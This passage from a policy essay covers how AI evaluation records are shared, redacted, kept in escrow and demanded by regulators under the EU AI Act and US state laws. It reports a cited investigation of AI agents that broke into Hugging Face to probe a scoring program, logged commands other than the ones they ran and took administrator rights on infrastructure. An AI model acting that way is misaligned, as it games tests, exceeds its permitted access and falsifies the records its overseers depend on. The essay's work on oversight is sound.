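where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of public and private questions. With 80 public questions and 20 private ones, that comes to 10 percentage points, so a gap of nearly 20 points could be due to chance. With 500 in each set, it falls to about 2.5 points, and a gap of 5 becomes noticeable. Few tests of dangerous capabilities have that many questions. For a small test, the sensible choice is to keep nearly all of it private.

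A canary string is a unique piece of random text that an evaluator puts in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Evaluators can also check whether a model can complete the string, which would suggest that it trained on the files. The method works only if developers filter for the string and it stays with the questions. Someone who copies a question into a blog post will probably leave the string behind, and a program that converts a log into another format may drop it too. Evaluators who publish logs should put the string in each transcript, since people often share transcripts one at a time.

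Encrypting the logs, or putting them in a password-protected archive, keeps automated collectors from reading them. The evaluator can publish the password next to the archive so anyone can still open it. OpenAI recommends password protection and strict filtering for canary strings, but did not test either in its audit. Encryption no longer protects the logs once a reader reposts the decrypted contents.

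These precautions may not stop an agent with internet access. An agent capable of difficult programming can find a password on a web page and use it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers, as Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*. Evaluators therefore need to restrict what agents can reach during a test, however they handle the logs afterwards.

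Canary strings and encryption take very little effort and are worth using for a public benchmark, but neither protects a test well enough to justify publishing one that nobody could replace. An evaluator can also limit the logs it publishes to questions it is about to retire, which would let outsiders look for faults in its methods without exposing the questions still in use.

### Measurements that would settle it

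An experiment could measure contamination directly. An evaluator would write 1,000 harmless questions and divide them at random into four groups of 250. It would publish the logs for one group as plain text, for another with canary strings and for a third in encrypted form, and keep the last group private. Because the groups differ only by chance, a model trained afterwards should score about the same on all four unless it learned from the published logs. At a success rate of 80%, a gap of about 7 points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single model, and combining results from several models could reveal smaller gaps. However, the evaluator would have to wait for developers to train new models.

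How much a record helps attackers is quicker to test. An evaluator could recruit skilled testers, give some the public version of a finding and others the full transcripts, and measure how long each group takes to get past the safeguard. Repeating the test after the developer's fix would show how much danger remained. If the transcripts saved only a few minutes, the case for withholding them would be weak. Developers could also count real attempts to use a jailbreak before and after its publication, and an embedded evaluator could check the count.

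Evaluators could adapt Moore's method to detect leaks by planting a unique web address in each copy of a confidential log. A visit would show that someone had opened the copy and which recipient had held it. A lack of visits would be weaker evidence that no copy had leaked, because a careful thief might never follow the link.

Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to collect data on which threats occur and which controls work, and to use it to revise their ratings. The data should include evaluations that ended without a leak, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a handful of known incidents came from 50 evaluations or 5,000.

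## Who controls redaction, publication and retention

Some evaluation records contain details that are too dangerous or too commercially valuable to publish, so someone has to redact them. The developer knows best which details would help a rival or an attacker, but it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. If the developer holds the record, or is allowed to edit or delete it, a good result is weak evidence even when nobody has altered the record.

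Suppose evaluators inspect 20 companies and find a serious weakness at six of them. If they publish everything, readers know which six. If companies may redact whatever they like and three of the six remove the finding, 17 reports look clean, and three of those (18%) omit a serious weakness. If all six remove it, every report looks clean and readers learn nothing from them, because the chance that a given company has a serious weakness is still 30%, as it was before publication.

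Readers recover most of this information if evaluators may say that a cut affects their conclusions. Suppose four of the 14 sound companies also make important cuts, for honest reasons such as protecting a trade secret. Readers then see three reports with bad news, ten clean ones and seven with a warning. They can rely on the ten and should be wary of the seven, three of which hide a weakness. The example assumes that evaluators find every weakness and give every warning they should. Even so, an honest company might want limits on its own right to redact, because without them readers can't tell it from a company with something to hide.

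### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of these rules because the evaluators described the terms they worked under. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they arrived at OpenAI on the evening of July 29 for a planned two days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the records and how complete the records were, OpenAI invited them back for two days on August 5 and two more on August 15.

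The extra visits changed the evidence considerably. For the first two, the evaluators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds agents that took part in the attack but tends to miss agents that knew of it and stayed out. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the evaluators already had, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board where the attack took shape. The final report draws on about 1,300 transcripts, so the early drafts used less than a quarter of them. On the third visit, the evaluators also learned that a term they had taken for a phase of a group project was usually the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

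OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the evaluators noticed no sign of redaction. But a company that chooses the search terms can shape a finding, perhaps unintentionally, without redacting anything. Evaluators should ask how a company selected the records as well as what it removed from them.

At the end of the evaluation, the evaluators still couldn't query the research model that ran most of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The evaluators also still had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset, though OpenAI supplied more data several times. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

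The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI had added. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed a broader inquiry that would include root causes, and acknowledged that it could take weeks or months.

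OpenAI also set the review period, June 26 to July 13. It chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, which both Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support. This cutoff makes sense for a study of that attack, but agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13, and the evaluators saw no transcripts from those later days.

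### Too much to read

Many of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the message board held over 70,000 messages and files. That was too much for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the evaluators didn't catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The evaluators checked what they could by hand, but they had to defer substantially to the agents, and they expect that errors remain.

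The choice of model also raises a question of independence. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The evaluators noticed no lies in its work but aren't confident they would have spotted one. A rival company's model would have been a useful check, but using it would have meant sending unredacted transcripts outside OpenAI, which a developer wants to avoid. An open model run on-site could have provided a check without that risk.

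The agents under investigation had also tampered with the evidence. In over 7% of the transcripts, the log showed at least one command that differed from the one the agent had run. All the cases the evaluators found were small experiments and easy to spot. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator rights on infrastructure running the software that hosted the message board, which OpenAI copied on July 20. The evaluators think it unlikely that agents altered the board but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had given an outsider a hash of the board every evening, the evaluators could have checked whether old entries had changed.

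The evaluators checked for missing records by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Other evaluators could use the same method wherever two systems record the same events. In this case, the method was better suited to detecting accidental gaps than fraud, because OpenAI supplied both sets of records.

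### What the evaluators concluded and what OpenAI cut

Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers, which differs from press accounts of the motive. The first conclusion is safer because it rests largely on counting and the random sample supports it. The second depends on reading the agents' reasoning, which other AI agents had selected and summarised.

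OpenAI agreed at the outset that the evaluators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, it could remove any information that wasn't already public. It used this power in several places, citing intellectual property:

- The evaluators' private report to OpenAI quoted the models' reasoning word for word more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version, so the evaluators paraphrased some of the others and marked them with special brackets.
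- It removed figures about the length of the transcripts.
- It removed some context about how the research model was trained and used.

Replacing a quotation with a paraphrase loses more than it seems to, because readers have to rely on the paraphraser's judgment of whether an agent sounded reluctant or eager instead of deciding for themselves. In a few cases the evaluators weren't sure what the original meant, and they marked those words as well.

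The evaluators and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each cut. The evaluators state on the cover that, except where the text says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is the warning in the 20-company example. It was where the evaluators could tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe it.

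Such a statement can't cover pressure that evaluators put on themselves. OpenAI commented on emphasis and tone as well as on confidential information, and METR made some changes in response. METR writes that it knew a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but readers can't know how the report would have read if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill. A second evaluator could get some idea by comparing the public report with the first private draft, if somebody keeps that draft.

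### Limits on the right to redact

Several organisations have proposed narrower rules. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and request cuts, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any cut is material to the conclusions. They compare this with a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which lists the permitted grounds for cuts. The AI Evaluator Forum has its own list, and SecureBio applies another.

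| Terms | Grounds for a cut | Protection for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Any nonpublic information beyond the general scope and terms | Agreed descriptions of cuts and a statement on their importance |
| Amodei's proposal | Security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity, third parties' confidential information | No cutting a finding just because it is unfavourable |
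| AI Evaluator Forum | Critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety | A time limit, and full editorial control for the evaluator |
| SecureBio | Dangerous biological information and protected intellectual property | No cutting to conceal performance, and a statement on whether cuts affect the conclusions |

The lists are an improvement, but they all include trade secrets in some form, which is the ground OpenAI gave for its cuts. Amodei's wording might have allowed all of those cuts. The forum's word "critical" is stricter. A rival might learn something from the length of a transcript, but it would be hard to call OpenAI's interest in hiding it critical.

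The ban on cutting unfavourable findings is hard to enforce because it depends on the developer's motive, which outsiders can't see. A developer that dislikes a finding can usually point to a trade secret connected to it. A more practical test is whether the evaluator can state the finding without revealing the secret. In the 300-attempt example, the evaluator can withhold the six sensitive transcripts and still report that six attempts exposed a weakness. If the developer wants that statement removed too, it is objecting to the finding itself.

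Without a time limit, a developer can block publication by never finishing its review, even if it has no formal veto. Neither the forum nor Charnock and colleagues specify a number of days. The contract should set a deadline and say that the evaluator may publish if the developer misses it.

Developers can fairly object that a list of permitted cuts written in advance could easily miss a real secret. Nobody at OpenAI could have known in July what a thousand transcripts would contain. The evaluators themselves left out some of OpenAI's search terms because those terms named outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident. One answer is to give the developer a broad right to hold back a passage for, say, 30 days and a narrow right to remove it for good. The developer would have time to warn a third party or fix a flaw, but would need a listed reason to keep the passage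 secret after that.

METR's Frontier Risk Report shows that an evaluator can be free to publish without marking every redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR nonpublic information for the report and let it publish without their approval, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR had far less freedom in the Hugging Face investigation. But the published version of the report leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't always tell where something is missing. A contract should provide for both freedom to publish and visible redaction.

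OpenAI's terms have improved. Its pilot with Apollo Research limits the company's usual right to approve whatever an evaluator publishes. Readers know this only because the terms became public. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to nonpublic information under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. Readers who don't know the terms can't tell what it means when a paragraph, or even a whole report, is missing.

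Material cut from the public version can still go to some readers. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered communication with the board. Access to the board helps when managers want to suppress a finding, but less so when the board agrees with them, which is a reason to involve someone outside the company.

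### Who keeps the notes

Deletion is worse than redaction because redacted material still exists, and nobody can reverse a deletion when a dispute arises. Charnock and colleagues suggest rules for handling the evaluator's notes but don't say how long anyone should keep them.

Developers have good reasons to want early deletion. Old transcripts may contain personal data or instructions that stay dangerous for years, and any stored copy could be stolen or demanded by a court. An agreement can deal with court demands separately. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator notify the developer where the law allows and ask the court to treat sensitive material as confidential.

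If a contract requires zero data retention by the developer and also requires the evaluator to delete its logs after 90 days, no one will have the logs after that. The parties should decide which of them will keep a lasting copy before either promises to delete anything. They should also suspend deletion while anyone is disputing the result.

The model needs a retention rule as well, because if a company erases it, the transcripts are the only remaining evidence of how it behaved. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack is encrypted, so a later investigator could in principle still test it if OpenAI kept the key.

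The lasting copy should include intermediate work. Parts of the Hugging Face report describe experiments that the evaluators ran on a smaller set of transcripts and couldn't repeat on the final set of 1,300. A later reader would also need the smaller set, the prompts given to the analysis agents and the pages the agents wrote in response to check those parts.

### How escrow could work

A neutral party can hold evaluation records in escrow and release them only under conditions that the developer and evaluator accepted beforehand. These conditions might be a challenge to a published finding, a review by a second evaluator, or a lawful request from a regulator. Escrow prevents the developer from secretly destroying the records and the evaluator from taking them away.

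The escrow agent could become a new target for thieves. Encryption reduces this risk if no single party has the key. Secret sharing can split a key among the developer, the evaluator and the agent so that any two of them can rebuild it. The key can be pictured as the height at which a sloping line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each party holding one point on the line. Two points are enough to draw the line and find the key, but countless lines pass through a single point, so one party alone can't work out the key. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single point gives no information about the key.

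The evaluator and the agent can open the file together if the developer refuses to cooperate in a dispute, and the developer and the agent can do so if the evaluator goes out of business. The agent can't read the file on its own, and neither can anyone who breaks into its computers. The agent could still lose the file, so a second copy should be kept elsewhere. The developer also has to accept that the evaluator and the agent could together open its secrets, so the choice of agent deserves as much negotiation as the choice of evaluator.

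Escrow may be a mistake for a transcript that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, because it creates an extra copy in some form. The evaluator could instead have a government institute read the passage and record its judgement, then destroy the passage and keep its hash. The text can't be recovered from the hash, but the hash would show whether a copy that surfaced later was genuine.

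### Bans on training

Retention can also lead to contamination, because a developer that keeps test questions can train on them. SecureBio forbids firms to train on any part of its evaluations. It also regularly compares models' scores on shared and unshared tasks, and reserves the right to decline an evaluation if the protections are too weak. It makes sense not to rely on the ban alone, since an outside evaluator has almost no way to see what went into a training run.

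A ban on training on the test should also cover material made from it. Otherwise a developer could have a model rewrite every question and train on the new versions without technically breaching the contract.

Safeguard tests need an exception, however. The evaluator in the 300-attempt example sends the developer six transcripts to help it repair its safeguards. One of the usual repairs is to train the model to refuse similar requests, which a total ban would prevent. The contract could allow the developer to use those six transcripts only for safety training.

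### What financial auditors have to keep

Financial auditors solved much of this problem after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Staff of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed documents from their audits of the company. In 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors of listed companies. Its documentation standard, AS 1215, governs their working papers.

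The standard requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when, and include any evidence that contradicts the final conclusion. The auditor must assemble the complete file within 14 days of releasing the report, under a 2024 amendment that reduced the limit from 45 days, and keep it for seven years. After the assembly date, the auditor may add to the file but not delete from it, and each addition must include a date, a name and a reason.

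Investors never see a financial auditor's working papers. They see a short report, which they can place some trust in because the audit firm keeps the papers, the audited company can't edit them, and PCAOB inspectors can demand them. Keeping the papers secret does little damage under those conditions. An AI evaluation meets none of these conditions if the developer holds the evaluators' notes and decides what happens to them.

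AI evaluators could adopt most of the standard as it stands. In the Hugging Face investigation, the rule about naming who did the work would have required recording, for every anecdote in the report, whether a person had read the transcript or only an AI agent's summary. The rule about contradictory evidence would have required keeping the analysis agents' mistakes along with the corrections. The seven-year retention period is harder to adopt because evaluation records, unlike a bank's old invoices, might contain a working jailbreak or a weapons recipe. The most hazardous passages therefore need stricter storage or earlier deletion. For the other records, seven years seems long when a company may withdraw the model after one or two, but the methods used to test it will shape later evaluations.

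The comparison with financial auditing is also limited, because a gap in an evaluator's file is more likely to be permanent. A financial auditor can usually return to the bank or the warehouse and count again, but an evaluator can't go back to the model once access has ended.

### A redaction notice readers could use

With suitable terms, the evaluator in the 300-attempt example could print a notice like this one at the front of its report.

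> We sent this report to the developer on March 2 and gave it 15 working days to respond. The developer asked for 11 cuts, and we accepted nine. Six remove transcripts that show how to get past the safeguards, and three remove details of the developer's servers. We refused the other two because they would have hidden a finding. The nine cuts don't affect the 30% success rate, but the six missing transcripts contain all the evidence for our conclusion about the safeguards. A government institute has read them and agrees with us. An escrow agent will hold a file containing the full log, our notes and the first draft for seven years. The hash below identifies the file. We attach our contract with the developer.

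Readers need to know how many passages were cut from a report, because several omissions that seem harmless individually may together remove the basis for a conclusion. They also need the reason for each cut, so they can tell whether it removed attack instructions or trade secrets. Lawyers already do something similar when they withhold documents from the other side in a lawsuit, listing each document with the ground for withholding it.

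Readers can check the contract and the deadline themselves. They have to trust the evaluator's claim that the server details didn't matter, but a second evaluator could open the escrowed file, compare it with the hash and publicly contradict that claim. The first draft would show whether the original evaluator had softened anything after hearing from the developer.

If a developer refuses some of these terms, the evaluator should insist on the right to disclose which ones. Readers who know that there is no escrow, or that the developer made the final decision on every redaction, can then give the report less weight.

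## What regulators and auditors can require

A regulator with legal power can demand records from an unwilling developer, whereas an evaluator who wants escrow or a publication deadline has to persuade the developer to agree. Supporters of such powers think accountability can't depend on a company's goodwill. Sceptics expect that companies will become more guarded and officials will learn little.

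Voluntary sharing has produced the most detailed evidence so far, including METR's findings at Anthropic and the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI chose the review period, the search terms and the cuts for the Hugging Face investigation.

As of December 4, 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force. Illinois and New York have passed laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, with the Illinois audits starting a year later. The US federal government and six companies have signed an accord that nobody can enforce.

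### Requests and evaluations under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission power over developers of general-purpose models, whom the Act calls "providers." The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could engage with developers only informally until August 2, 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask developers for the documentation the Act requires them to write, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose, legal basis and deadline of its request. The developer must answer, and it remains responsible for errors even if its lawyers reply on its behalf.

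If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* of July 2026, the access can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. On paper, this exceeds even white-box access (AL3).

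The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the officials' access. This keeps the developer from working out what the officials suspect, but it also leaves the developer with no record of that access, so the Commission should keep its own.

The rules on independence could exclude many of the best-qualified experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer under review, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI. The rule doesn't automatically bar them, but the Commission would have to weigh those agreements, and the developer may object.

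Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the fines. A developer that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

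### What happens to a file in Brussels

Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. The July regulation places the same duties on outside experts. The Commission therefore can't serve as a permanent archive for evaluation logs, so the developer, the evaluator or an escrow agent has to keep the lasting copy.

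Once the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine, it can require a document's owner to justify each confidentiality claim, supply a version with visible redactions, and briefly describe what each one removed. If the owner doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. These terms are better for readers than those of the Hugging Face investigation, because the party that wants confidentiality must justify it.

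The same proceedings could expose an evaluator's secrets. A developer accused of an infringement has a right to see the evidence. The full documents go only to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not share them with the developer. But if the file contains private test questions, people paid by the developer will read them. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, and an evaluator who hands over private questions should ask for that at the start.

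Evaluators also need to check the rules on delivery. The European Commission treats a file as never received if it contains malware. The log of a hacking exercise may well include working attack code, which a virus scanner could flag. Senders can fix the problem, but a developer and the AI Office would do better to agree on a safe format before the deadline. Each file also needs a qualified electronic signature, which doesn't replace a hash made on the day of the test.

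### What the Code of Practice asks developers to write down

The Act contains little detail about evaluation records, but the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides more. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the others must meet the same legal obligations in another way.

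The chapter's main document is the model report, which a signatory gives to the AI Office when releasing a model. In it, the signatory explains how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it tried to draw out the model's full ability, and how the results compare with human performance. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must supply any other transcript that matters for understanding a risk, and the AI Office can later ask for a larger random sample. Random sampling is the chapter's most useful requirement for checking a finding, because the developer can't choose only flattering examples.

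Signatories also commit to having qualified outside evaluators test their models. They can skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The model report should include the evaluators' reports where confidentiality agreements allow, so a restrictive contract could keep a report out. Signatories also promise not to train on the inputs and outputs of these tests without permission, which SecureBio otherwise has to negotiate for itself.

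Under the chapter, evaluations should be reproducible, meaning that other people could repeat them with the same data, code and conditions. A developer can support a claim of reproducibility by citing an outside replication or by giving the AI Office its evaluation data and code. It must keep documentation of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after release. This duty doesn't clearly cover every transcript, but a developer that deletes transcripts couldn't supply a larger sample of them when asked.

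The public gets a summary of the report only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Disclosure is therefore layered, and the developer writes both the full and the public version.

### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them, but Mondaq explains that those companies were asked about copyright and training data. The office sent separate questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring to developers of some of the most advanced models.

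In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

In October, the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after it found the documents they had voluntarily provided about the summer's break-ins insufficient. This is the best argument for giving regulators legal power to demand documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports these events, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin had not verified the Euronews account independently.

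On November 6, the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which affected the EU, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

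Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that every company had answered the August requests and that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires. But she lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said formal investigations were a possible next step.

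After three months of compulsory questions, the regulator still depended partly on newspapers for information. Virkkunen said one reason was that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Regulators can't obtain a log that nobody made, so requiring companies to keep records matters as much as having the power to demand them.

The AI Act's scope is also disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in the coverage say this exempts the summer's incidents. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as deliberate testing outside a laboratory, and an accidental break-in fits that definition poorly. The dispute matters much more for a model that never leaves the company, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, than for a released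 model, whose model report has to describe the evaluations anyway.

### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a check on the developer's compliance with the law and on its internal controls.

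Illinois SB 315 bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. The developer chooses and hires the auditor, so it can still shop around for a lenient one. The act also sets rules on access, retention and the publication of results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Summaries of the Illinois law differ on who gets to read the audit. Carahsoft says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, says the public receives summaries and regulators receive redacted versions. In both accounts, the report officials routinely receive is redacted, so they would see less than an AI Office official reading a model report.

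Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A company with revenue in the billions could treat these fines as a running cost. The reaction of its customers and insurers to a failed audit may matter more to it.

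California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report in which they summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far third-party evaluators took part. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue.

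SB 53 has the clearest redaction rule of the American laws. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The rule has a loophole for evaluation records because it covers only information that a developer removed from a published document, not transcripts that were never in it. In the 300-attempt example, a developer that cut a sentence about the safeguard weakness from its report would have to keep that sentence, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to keep the six supporting transcripts.

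New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same template as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and the penalties match those in Illinois. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to keep those records until five years after the model went out of use. California's template has no such requirement. Neither New York nor California requires an annual audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

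Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. As introduced, SB 813 would have let private organisations designated by the attorney general certify developers, giving them some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. Neither would have forced a developer to open its logs, since certification was optional and AB 1405 placed its duties on auditors. SB 813 would have rewarded developers for accepting scrutiny, whereas the other laws punish them for refusing it, but certifiers might have competed for customers by setting weaker requirements.

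### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its commitment by refusing to show its auditor a transcript does not break the law.

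The accord addresses some of the same matters as the Illinois act and applies to companies more than a year before the first Illinois audit. It may also establish practices that a later law could make compulsory. But it does not give any official an enforceable right to the auditor's file, and an auditor whose client withholds records can only complain or resign.

| Regime | Records the developer must produce or keep | Who may see them | After a refusal |
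|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model report with random samples; evaluation documentation for ten years | AI Office and its experts; the public sees a summary at most | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; restriction or recall of the model |
| Illinois SB 315 (in force 2027, audits from 2028) | Safety framework, risk summaries, annual audit | The auditor; officials and the public see summaries or redacted reports | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
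| California SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries; redacted information for five years | The public sees the redacted version; the state receives incident reports and internal-use summaries | Penalties up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (in force 2027) | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | The public and the state | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
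| White House accord | Internal controls and an external audit, by promise | Whoever the company allows | No legal penalty |

### From the published 30% to the logs

Suppose the developer in the 300-attempt example publishes this sentence with its new model: "An outside evaluator found that the model broke into its target in 90 of 300 attempts (30%)." An official doubts the claim. The evaluator holds the logs because the developer agreed to retain no data.

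The official in Brussels starts with the model report. It should explain how the evaluator scored the attempts and disclose that a reviewer changed 30 of the scores. It should also include at least five random transcripts, plus the six that expose the safeguard weakness, since those clearly matter to understanding a risk.

Five transcripts are a weak check on a percentage. If the developer had published the uncorrected 40%, a random sample of five would include at least one of the 30 false successes only about 41% of the time. Even then, the official would have to notice that the file in question was empty. A random sample of 28 would raise the chance of including one to about 95%, so the official should use the right to ask for more transcripts.

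The official then requests all 300 logs under Article 91 but may not get them. Articles 91 and 92 apply to the model's provider and its representative, and place no duty on an outside evaluator. The developer can truthfully reply that it has no copy. It could ask the evaluator for one, but it would then see the private test questions, which the data retention agreement was meant to prevent.

The Commission could run its own test under Article 92. That would produce new evidence about the model but wouldn't show whether the first evaluator had counted properly. Even with the same tasks, two properly counted runs of 300 attempts could differ by about seven percentage points by chance alone, or more if attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

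Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a developer in Illinois must say how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments. An auditor in 2028 can check whether the evaluator exists, whether the test took place, and whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework promises that someone will review transcripts, the auditor can ask for proof of the review. These checks don't establish whether a figure such as 30% is right, and an auditor could approve every control without opening a log.

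California officials receive less information by default, because the published report contains a summary and the state doesn't automatically get the full version. But an attorney general who opens an investigation or files a lawsuit can seek more by subpoena, including from people other than the developer. The attorney general might therefore obtain the evaluator's logs more directly than the AI Office can, though only after finding grounds to suspect a violation, and if the evaluator has kept the logs.

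| Record | AI Office | Illinois auditor, from 2028 | California attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Method, scoring and corrections | Yes, in the model report | If the audit requires it | Through an investigation |
| Sample transcripts | At least five, more on request | If the audit requires it | Through an investigation |
| All 300 logs, held by the evaluator | Only if the developer can obtain them | Only if the evaluator cooperates | By subpoena, if they still exist |
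| The evaluator's notes and abandoned runs | No direct power | Only if the evaluator cooperates | By subpoena, if they still exist |

The evaluation contract can close most of the gap in regulators' access by authorising the evaluator to answer their requests directly, without passing the logs through the developer. Regulators would then get the complete record, and the developer still wouldn't see the test questions. Legislators could achieve the same thing by extending the duty to answer requests to anyone who tests a model for its developer.

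### Courts, seizures and public-records requests

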